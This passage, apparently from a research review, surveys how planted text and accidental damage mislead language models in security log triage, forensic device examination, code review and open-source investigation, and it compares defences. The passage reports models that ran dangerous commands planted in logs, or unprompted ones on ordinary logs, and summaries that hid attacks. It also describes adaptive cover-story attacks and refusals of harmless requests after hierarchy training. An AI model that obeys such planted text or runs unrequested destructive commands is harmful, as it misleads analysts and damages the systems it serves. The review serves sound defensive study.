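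> A visitor requested a product page, and the server responded normally.

Both statements may be true, but an analyst who reads only the summary wouldn't learn that there had been an attack. Checking the model's output for false "benign" labels wouldn't reveal it either. According to Pandey and Bhujang, imitated structure distorted 96% of the summaries but produced an explicit benign label in 0%, so this check would have missed nearly all the successful attacks.

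The 0% may be too low, because the one distorted summary that Pandey and Bhujang print describes the traffic as routine and says it has been classified as benign. They may have counted only labels in a separate field. If so, searching the summaries for the word "benign" would have caught some of the 96%, but not any that left the attack out.

Bad advice was less common than bad summaries but can do harm more directly. With imitated structure, the model advised taking no action or not raising the alarm on 39% of real attacks.

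### Does this still happen with newer models?

The 68% and 96% figures may not hold for other systems. Pandey and Bhujang tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, on artificial logs. It may be unusually susceptible to reassurance, which also affected it more than the other models in the code experiments by Alexopoulos and colleagues.

The study shows how quickly such results go out of date. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator of a model, based on earlier research, and compared its predictions with GPT-4o-mini's behaviour. The simulator predicted that direct commands would suppress 92% of malicious labels when there was no defence, but they suppressed 0% in GPT-4o-mini.

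They also used only a fixed attacker. Canale tested both a fixed and an adaptive attacker on two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4. The fixed instructions had almost no effect, causing Flash-Lite to close one case and Gemini 4 none.

The adaptive attacker was another model, which wrote a piece of text, saw only whether the alert had been closed, and tried again. The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a claim that the activity was authorised maintenance, and contained no instructions. The table includes both the attacks that each model closed without any planted text and those it closed because of the attacker's text.

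| Model | Attacks closed, no planted text | Attacks closed, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19 of 46 (41%) | 34 of 46 (74%), within eight attempts |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 (14%) | 8 of 28 (29%), within four attempts |

The newer, stronger model was harder to mislead, but the attacker still doubled the number of attacks the model missed. That is only four more misses, and Gemini 4 doesn't always give the same verdict on the same alert, so some of them could be due to chance.

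A real intruder usually can't see a security team's verdicts. But a company that sells a log-review product normally ships the same instructions to every customer, so an attacker could buy a copy and practise on it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about commercial forensic software.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates for fixed text in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. They tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained planted text. The average success rate without defences was 83%. Attacks that spread the text over several entries, so that a filter reading one entry at a time would miss it, still succeeded 76% of the time.

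These figures average four goals: hiding an attack, raising false alarms, extracting information and taking control of the model's output. They are therefore not suppression rates, and a model that is easy to distract might still recognise most attacks. The models and wording also differed from Canale's, and only a test of the same text on the same models could show how much each difference matters.

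### When the model can act on what it reads

Some companies let a model fix problems as well as report them. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) asked eight models to investigate faults in a cloud service and gave them tools for running commands. Shah planted harmful commands in 32 error reports and logs, and ran each model five times on every one. Ten further logs contained only ordinary errors. The software intercepted every command, so none took effect.

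| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on ordinary logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 99% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 88% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33% | 41% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 16% | 58% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 43% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 0% |

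The last column matters because some ordinary logs described repairs that somebody had already finished, and Llama 3.3 often carried them out again. Shah concludes that a model that treats any command in a log as an order is dangerous even without an attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on ordinary logs as on altered ones, so the planted text may have had little effect on it apart from the 9% of runs in which it copied the planted command.

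Noticing the planted text evidently didn't stop it from affecting Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model noticed the text in 72% of runs and never ran a planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands of its own in 19% of runs on the altered logs and in none on the ordinary ones.

As in Pandey and Bhujang's study, text that resembled ordinary company procedure worked better than blatant commands. In five runs of each, GPT-4o never obeyed one blatant command but always obeyed one that cited an official procedure. When Shah told the models to report their findings and change nothing, the rate at which they ran the planted command fell to 2% or less for every model except Llama 3.3, which still ran it 30% of the time.

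### Has anyone tested this on real logs?

There don't appear to be any published success rates for planted text in a working company's logs. Shah wrote his logs by hand, Pandey and Bhujang generated theirs from templates, and Canale used a simulation. Canale also tested the conventional parts of his system on real login records from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, where they detected a team of simulated intruders only once within a realistic number of false alarms. The test shows how much harder real logs can be, but it didn't involve planted text.

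Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the 2026 DEF CON security conference, describes a test that follows planted text through a log system of the kind companies use. According to its abstract, the poster will identify which fields carry the text to the model, but the abstract gives no figures. The benchmark in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) replays recorded network activity and gives the model a single alert, so the model must find the rest of the evidence itself. Adding planted text to such recordings would make a more realistic test than single log entries.

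Real systems may make an attack easier or harder. For example, a log system that shortens long fields might cut off the planted text, or it might keep that text and cut off the evidence of the attack.

### Logs damaged by accident

Before a program or model analyses logs, other software usually *parses* them, which means splitting each line into its fixed wording and the details that vary. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the boundary between the two is often unclear. Take this line:

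```
Deleted report by Anna
```

The log line "deleted report by Anna" could mean that Anna deleted a file called "report", or that somebody deleted a file called "report by Anna". If the parser picks the wrong reading, the model may blame the wrong person even though it handles its input perfectly. Log formats also change when developers update their software. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) warns that parsing errors affect every later step, and that people may trust a model too much if they tested it only on cleanly parsed logs.

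Truncation can do more damage. Suppose a log shows forty failed logins followed by a successful one, and the software cuts off the last line because the file is too long. A model that reports a failed attack has read the shortened log correctly, so this isn't strictly a perturbation, but the report still misleads the security team. Breitinger and colleagues point out that a suspect could cause truncation on purpose by supplying more material than the model can take in.

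Mixed time formats can also cause errors. One phone record in a forensic case study contains the number 1617477858090, which counts the milliseconds since the start of 1970. It corresponds to 19:24 on 3 April 2021 in universal time and 15:24 on the US East Coast. If one log uses universal time and another uses local time, a model that ignores the difference could put events in the wrong order. An analyst might then think that a file was copied before the intruder arrived. Nobody seems to have measured how often models make this kind of mistake.

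The best measurements of accidental damage come from Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection*. They trained an older model, Llama 2 7B, to find faults in three public sets of system logs, then introduced errors at rates of 5%, 15% and 25%. They scored it by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the faults and raises few false alarms. Llama 2 averaged 98.9 out of 100 on clean logs and lost about 0.1% of that on average when they added errors. Structural damage to the logs did less harm than changes in their meaning.

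That is reassuring for a model trained on one kind of log, but most security teams prompt a general model. In the same study, methods that relied only on written prompts averaged just 58 to 61 on clean logs. One of them got a perfect robustness score, which means only that errors didn't change its poor results. The tests also covered computer faults, not break-ins, and one of the three kinds of error was wrong labels, which aren't part of the prompt data.

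Missing context may matter more than damaged lines. Security teams keep tables that show who owns each device and account. When Canale removed these tables, the share of all attacks that reached an analyst through Flash-Lite fell from 30% to 21%.

### Seized phones and computers

Digital forensic examiners search seized devices for evidence. They are worse off than log reviewers in one respect, because a suspect may have written almost everything on the device. Breitinger and colleagues describe a *perception gap*, in which the examiner, conventional software and the model may each detect something different in the same file.

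One demonstration used Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model connected to a forensic program. The device under examination held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note that described them as triceratopses. When the examiner asked whether there were any pictures of rhinos, the model answered no and cited the note. Gemma can interpret images, but the forensic program passed it only text, so it could not check the note against the photographs. The examiner could have found the error by opening either photograph.

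In one of two other demonstrations, a planted note led the model to save a false report that the device was faulty. In the other, a note led the model to contact an outside website, which could have warned the suspect. The model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility that this note was an attack, but the model still complied. Both attacks required the examiner to have given the model extra permission to save files or use the network.

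Breitinger and colleagues report one run of each demonstration, so their results show that such attacks are possible but not how often they work. Nakajima (2026), in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, measured how often attempts to hide evidence from forensic assistants succeeded. The success rates, each based on 50 trials, ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model and how the analyst phrased the request.

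Models also make mistakes with evidence that nobody has tampered with. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2026), GPT-4 extracted 42 items, such as names, messages and times, from a phone prepared for a forensics competition. Of these, 40 were correct. The errors came from missing or corrupted records. For example, the model linked a time to Twitter although nothing in the data supported the link.

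The study also reports that the model found 100% of the relevant evidence, but Khatiwala and colleagues assumed this by setting the number of missed items to zero for the 2,000 rows of data they processed. A missed message could matter more to a court than either of the two errors.

They instructed the model to correct inconsistencies, which is questionable when the text is evidence. In one printed example, the raw record contains an email address that begins "heisenbergercarro", and the cleaned version begins "heisenbergcarro", with a confidence of 10 out of 10. This may only be a typing error in the paper, but in a real case the shortened address could belong to someone else.

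### Public sources

*Open-source investigation* means gathering evidence from public material such as websites, social media posts and leaked documents. Anyone can publish such material, so a person under investigation could write a page for the investigator's model to find.

Nico Dekens, who trains investigators, warns in *When the Source Attacks Back* (2026) about what he calls the clean summary problem. An investigator gives a model a hundred pages of posts, documents and chats, and gets back a timeline with the main people and places. The model may have left out the one post that contradicts the rest, perhaps because of an instruction planted in the material. The investigator may then spend days on the wrong person without noticing that anything is missing.

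Dekens offers this as a warning, without measurements. It fits Pandey and Bhujang's finding that the model often omitted an attack or played it down when summarizing logs. But a log entry is a single short text. A hundred pages from many authors might contain enough contradicting material to outweigh a planted passage, or might give a model more chances to miss the post that matters.

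## Which measures reduce the effect, and what do they cost?

Developers can clean the data before a model reads it, change the prompt, train the model differently, let it reason longer, or check its answers. Researchers have had some success with each approach, but none has eliminated the effect.

Every measure also has drawbacks. Extra processing takes time and money, and a measure can harm valid input. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robots that take written commands, describes how cleaning text can leave the harmful change in place or turn a valid command into a different one, for example by removing punctuation that belongs to an object's name. Researchers who test a measure only on damaged text will miss the harm it does to valid text.

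### Before the model reads the data

The most obvious measure against typos is a spell-checker. In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) used one that replaced each word with its closest dictionary match before GPT-3.5 answered the question. They tested it against two kinds of letter errors on three sets of questions. The spell-checker raised accuracy in five of the six tests, for example from 87.0% to 92.1% on one set of school maths problems, but lowered it from 89.2% to 86.4% in the sixth. Mu and colleagues explain that such a program looks at each word separately, so it can replace an important maths term with an unrelated word.

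Finding typos is easier than repairing them. Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues wrote a program that looks for words that are rare, unexpected in context, or split into unusually many tokens. It found most of the damaged words with few false alarms (an F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect). They then had the program repair the text and tested four models on two tasks. The repairs did not significantly recover lost accuracy in any of the eight model-task combinations, and they significantly lowered it in one. With only 100 questions per combination, the tests could have missed a modest benefit. Some typos, such as 84 for 48, can't be repaired this way because nothing looks misspelled.

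Cleaning programs can also remove deliberate changes. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tests one that deletes zero-width spaces, turns Cyrillic look-alikes back into Latin letters, shortens runs of a repeated word, and drops any sentence containing a phrase from a list. The researchers finalized the program before testing it on attacks it wasn't written for. They also tried renaming the possible answers to A, B and C, so that a label planted in the text would match none of them. Neither these measures nor a more general cleaning program helped against two of the new attacks.

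Dropping sentences that contain listed phrases can also remove legitimate questions. The list includes the word "override", so the filter would delete a customer's sentence asking how to override a thermostat.

To find hidden text, a program can compare what a person sees with what the model receives. It would turn each page into an image, read the words in the image, and flag any words in the extracted text that are missing from the image. There appear to be no published tests of how well this works as a defence. It would probably raise false alarms on scanned documents with an invisible text layer, and whenever the program misreads the image.

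### Removing comments and descriptions

Deleting all comments before review is one way to keep false comments from misleading a code reviewer. Thornton tested this and three other measures on his samples of flawed code with deceptive comments. The last column of the table shows how many of 57 previously missed flaws the models found with each measure.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5.2 | Perplexity Sonar Pro | All four | Earlier misses found |
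|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 93.0% | 91.9% | 92.0% | | |
| Remove all comments | 96.9% | 89.0% | 95.9% | 91.0% | 93.2% | 17 of 57 |
| Review twice, with and without comments | 97.2% | 94.5% | 97.2% | 95.5% | 96.1% | 20 of 57 |
| Add findings from static analysis | 97.2% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.9% | 27 of 57 |
| Warn about suspicious comments | 96.9% | 92.8% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 95.1% | 0 of 57 |

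Thornton concludes that removing comments hurts weaker models because it also removes helpful explanations, but the evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek scored 93% on code with deceptive comments and 89% once the comments were removed, but it also scored 89% on code that never had comments. The gain with deceptive comments was within the range of chance, so the drop after removing them may be too.

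The first row is also an unfair baseline for the others, because it covers one kind of deceptive comment on all 100 samples, while the other rows appear to include the elaborate comments that Thornton used only on his 30 easier samples. Comparing the measures with each other is safer, and static analysis scores 3.7 points higher than comment removal. The 57 misses are also hard to explain, since the rates in the first row imply fewer than 30 for these four models.

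Reviewing the code twice and combining the results keeps the benefit of honest comments but doubles the cost. Combining the results can only add alarms, and Thornton didn't test any of the four measures for false alarms.

Removing descriptions worked better against attackers who argued that a change was safe. Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested two products in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, the first version of the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues. One was GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. For 12 of 34 harmful changes, it either accepted the change or gave an unclear answer. When the researchers told it to ignore the description and look only at the code, it rejected all 12.

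Claude Code, a similar product from Anthropic, failed to reject 16 of 17 harmful changes, some of them after the attacker had revised the description. With the description deleted, it rejected 11 of the 16. When also told to ignore the remaining notes on the change, it rejected four of the other five. The one it never rejected affected only unusual configurations.

These results show that the descriptions caused most of the failures. They don't show how the remedies affect honest changes, because the researchers tested them only on harmful ones. Without a description, a model might reject good changes because it can't tell what they are for. Some of Claude Code's reviews still mentioned the notes it had been told to ignore.

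### In the prompt

A developer can leave the data intact and tell the model not to trust it. In Pandey and Bhujang's log study, one set-up put each log field between tags and stated that the contents were untrusted data, not instructions. With this set-up, false claims of authority led the model to call an attack benign 15% of the time, down from 68%. But text that imitated the structure of a log still distorted 75% of summaries, down from 96%.

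Tags work only to the extent that the model has learned to follow them. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that StruQ marks data with special tokens, which a model may ignore if it hasn't been trained to use them. Repeating the developer's instructions after the user's message helps a little, but doesn't address instructions planted in documents.

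Thornton also tried a prompt that told models to treat all comments as untrusted. With an ordinary prompt, his five commercial models missed 14 flaws with deceptive comments that they had found without any. With the warning, there were only four such misses. But with the ordinary prompt, the models also found 13 flaws with deceptive comments that they had missed without any, so many of the 14 misses were probably due to chance, and the warning may have helped less than it appears. When a prompt made the models follow a fixed method, there were 10 misses, and Thornton thinks the method made them less likely to notice unexpected flaws.

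Warning a model about particular suspicious comments corrected none of the 57 earlier misses. Thornton attributes those misses to flaws that were hard to find, not to the comments, so a warning about the comments would not help.

A prompt can ask the model to correct accidental errors in a question before answering it. In Mu and colleagues' method, Robustness of Prompting, GPT-4o uses pairs of damaged and clean questions to write an instruction for correcting that kind of damage, then writes another for answering the corrected questions. The model being tested corrects the question in one call and answers it in the next.

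The table gives GPT-3.5's average accuracy on six sets of maths problems. On clean questions with an ordinary prompt, it was 84.3%.

| Change to the question | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with step-by-step examples | Correct, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or wrong letters | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| Words out of order | 78.4% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
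| Sound-alike words | 72.2% | 79.0% | 81.7% |
| Distractors | 58.9% | 58.4% | 74.0% |

Making the correction a separate step matters. In a smaller test with scrambled letters, telling GPT-3.5 to correct the text and answer in one step did no better than an ordinary prompt on one set of problems and worse on two others.

The gains were smaller for newer models. On a set of 254 harder problems, the method added between 1.3 and 3.8 points, depending on the type of damage, averaged over GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini. For two types of damage, the score with the method was higher than the score on clean questions without it, so either the method did more than repair the damage or chance played a part. Mu and colleagues don't report the method's effect on clean questions, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the correction.

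Each instruction was also written for one type of distortion. The instruction for typos was to fix the spelling, and the one for distractors was to remove details that don't affect the answer. A real service would have to handle all types at once, and an instruction to remove unimportant details could do harm if it led the model to drop a symptom that seemed unimportant from a patient's message.

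The method used 1.7 to 3 times as many tokens as an ordinary prompt, including the tokens for writing the instructions, which a service would do only once. For scrambled letters, correcting and answering alone took about 1.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary prompt, so at scale the extra call may matter more for speed than for price.

### Training on noisy text

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, can include damaged text so that the model learns to handle it. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports small gains from this. A Qwen model trained with half of its instructions altered scored 0.5 points higher on MMLU than the ordinary version in a test where 75% of the instructions were altered. Training on altered instructions sometimes raised scores on clean instructions too.

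Half a point is too little to rely on, especially since the researchers trained several versions of each model and the best of several will look good partly by luck. They also altered the instructions, not the data. Yang, Huang and colleagues provide stronger evidence for training against distractors.

Cleaning can remove the benefit of training on noisy text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of a program that detects AI-written text, compared models trained on raw text with models trained on cleaned text. The raw text already contained some of the tricks that people use to avoid detection, so the model learned from them, but cleaning removed those examples. The researchers conclude that robustness depends on whether the training text and the incoming text are treated the same way. A developer who cleans one should therefore check how the other is treated. The detector is much smaller than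 a chatbot, so the size of the effect may differ for chatbots.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Training can also teach a model which instructions to prioritize. An *instruction hierarchy* ranks the developer's instructions first, the user's second, and text from documents or other software last. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how developers fine-tune a model to apply this order. The model trains on examples in which these sources conflict, and learns to produce the answer that follows the higher-ranked one.

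Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in 2024 and tested it on GPT-3.5. Others have since added special markers for each source or trained models on pairs of better and worse answers. Thornton cites one such method, SecAlign, whose developers reported that it cut the success of planted instructions to about 0% without making the model less useful.

More general tests are less encouraging. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trained models to think about how a request relates to higher-ranked instructions before answering. This lowered attack success rates by at most 20 percentage points. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models followed a lower-ranked request over a higher-ranked one. Researchers are still building better training data, such as *IH-Challenge* (2026),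 a dataset for the most advanced models.

The main side effect is that a model that learns to distrust users may refuse harmless requests that only resemble a conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a training method that resolved conflicts more accurately than a standard method, with a fraction of the unnecessary refusals. This training also requires access to the model itself, so a company that rents a model can't do it.

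Ranking instructions should help less against false claims than against direct commands. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) defines the problem as deciding which instruction to follow when two conflict, but a false claim that a manager has approved a refund does not conflict with any instruction. This fits the log study, in which GPT-4o-mini resisted direct commands better than false claims of authority.

### While the model answers

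Letting a model reason step by step may help it detect a typo or ignore an irrelevant detail. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on the three most harmful word-level changes in Brittlebench.

| | Clean questions | Altered questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Reasoning raised accuracy on both kinds of question, but reduced the drop by only 0.41 points. It also introduced errors. Of 83,870 questions, the model answered 4.1% correctly only with reasoning and 1.7% correctly only without it.

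Romanou and colleagues then had GPT-5 rate the reasoning from 0 to 100. The ratings were about two points lower for altered questions and tended to be lower for wrong answers. They suggest that reasoning protects a model only when the altered text hasn't already damaged the reasoning. This is plausible, but GPT-5 had the correct answer when rating, which may have biased its ratings of reasoning that led to a different answer.

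*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) compared reasoning with two measures that take less computation, a general correction program and a warning that the question might contain typos. Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, and the typos changed letters inside or around these blocks. Only reasoning helped reliably. For one model, A.X-Light, it raised accuracy by at least 5.9 points for every type of typo.

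But reasoning also raised that model's accuracy on clean questions by 7.6 points, from 49.5% to 57.1%, so it may have made the model better at the questions without making it less sensitive to typos. The limit with reasoning was 1,024 output tokens per question, compared with 8 for a direct answer.

Adding worked examples to the prompt is less dependable. In Brittlebench, examples made model rankings more stable. For typos, the similarity between the clean and altered rankings rose from 0.82 to 0.95. But examples often increased the largest drop caused by padding. That drop grew from 16.5 to 27.3 points for Qwen 3 8B and from 10.5 to 16.2 for Llama 3.1 70B, but shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 for Llama 3.3 70B.

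### After the model answers

A developer can restrict what the model can output. Pandey and Bhujang compared four set-ups for reviewing logs. The first gave the model the log entry with little explanation. The second added the tags and the statement about untrusted data, and the third also replaced suspicious phrases with a marker. The fourth kept the tags and left the phrases in place, but limited the answer to a few fixed labels or sentences.

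The table shows how often planted text succeeded. The last two columns give the result for whichever of the four types worked best.

| Set-up | Average of all tests | False authority claims, labels | Best attack, summaries | Best attack, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry only | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Tags and statement | 17.3% | 15% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags, statement and phrase filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
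| Tags, statement and fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The average fell at every step, but false claims of authority changed labels more often after the second set-up. The rise from 15% to 22% could be chance, since each figure comes from 120 entries, but the rise from 15% to 33% (18 successes to 40) probably isn't. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has to pick from a short list, a false claim of authority leads it to choose "benign" in more close cases. The restriction also applies only to the answer, which the model gives after reading the claim.

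The average understates the risk because half of the attacks in it barely worked even without a defence, and an attacker wouldn't use those. Against the best attack on summaries or advice, fixed answers did no better than the phrase filter, within the margin of error. Pandey and Bhujang didn't test the two defences together.

Fixed answers also remove most of a summary's usefulness, because an analyst who gets one of a few standard sentences can't learn which account the intruder used. Restricting the model's actions instead preserves more of that usefulness. A model without a tool for running commands can't run one planted in the log, whatever text it produces.

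### Other tools and human reviewers

Thornton got his best result by running conventional static-analysis programs on the code and putting their findings in the prompt for the model to verify. The models then found 96.9% of the flaws, including 27 of the 57 (47%) they had missed before. DeepSeek, the weakest of the four models on code without comments, improved the most. The model checks specific findings instead of searching for the flaw unaided, and the method doesn't require an extra run of the language model.

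This is close to a best case because Thornton had confirmed that static analysis could detect every flaw in his set, whereas real programs also contain flaws that such tools miss. He also didn't rerun the models without a defence, so they might have found some of the 27 on a second try.

Incorrect notes from a tool can also do harm. Liu and Gao found that false reassurance did more damage than false alarms, so it seems safer to tell the model which parts of a prompt the tool flags than which parts it marks as clean.

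Human review is another independent check. Mitropoulos and colleagues advise projects to rely more on human reviewers for code from strangers. They expect people to find their misleading changes suspicious, but they didn't test this, and they note that programmers sometimes trust a model's security advice too much. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a person decide before a serious alert is dismissed. They also suggest requiring the model to cite the log fields behind any "benign" verdict, so that the person can check it faster.

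How much work human review takes depends on which answers people check. If an analyst rereads every alert that a model has closed, the model saves almost no work. Checking only serious alerts or a random sample takes less time but misses some errors.

### Why a defence can pass a fixed test and still fail

A test with fixed text measures how well a defence handles attacks that somebody has already written. A phrase filter may catch every example in a researcher's collection because the filter and the collection contain the same well-known phrases. An attacker who sees an attempt fail can respond in ways the test doesn't include, such as rewording it, moving the claim to a field the filter doesn't read, or making an argument that contains no suspicious phrase.

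Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a defence stops 88% of attempts, about the average for fixed answers in the log study. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once about 72% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower if some attacks never get through, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

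Mitropoulos and colleagues point out that this favours attackers of public software projects. The instructions given to the AI reviewer are often public, so an attacker can practise on a private copy, whereas the project reviews the final version once. The researchers haven't tested their own remedies against such an attacker. The descriptions in their test had been revised to persuade a reviewer who would read them, and the remedy then deleted them. An attacker who expected the deletion could put the same argument in comments or function names. The researchers suggest removing comments and replacing names too, though this would further reduce readability.

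A fair test would therefore tell the attacker about the defence and allow a stated number of attempts to revise the text to get past it. *Antares-Smaug* goes part of the way by testing on types of attack that the defence's designers haven't seen, but its attacker still doesn't respond to the defence.

### Accidental and deliberate changes need different measures

A correction step that recovers most of the accuracy lost to typing errors this month will probably do so next month, because customers don't change their spelling in response to it.

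| Measure | Accidental changes | Deliberate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling | Often helps, but can alter correct words | Little use against well-spelled claims |
| Removing invisible characters | Helps with stray characters from copying | Stops attacks that depend on them |
| Removing comments or descriptions | Removes outdated notes along with useful ones | Helps until the claim moves elsewhere |
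| Step-by-step reasoning | Raises accuracy, but barely reduces the drop | Not tested alone in these studies |
| Ranking instructions | Little effect expected on typos | Helps against commands more than false claims |
| Independent evidence | Helps whatever caused the error | Helps if the attacker can't alter it too |

Checking against independent evidence is the most promising measure for both. A static-analysis program ignores comments, and a company's own record of approved refunds doesn't change because a customer claims to have approval. But many tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether a scientific paper deserves acceptance, have no such record to check.

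Measures against accidental and deliberate distortions can also interfere with each other. A phrase filter may miss a misspelled instruction that a later correction step repairs. A developer who uses both should also run the filter on the corrected text.
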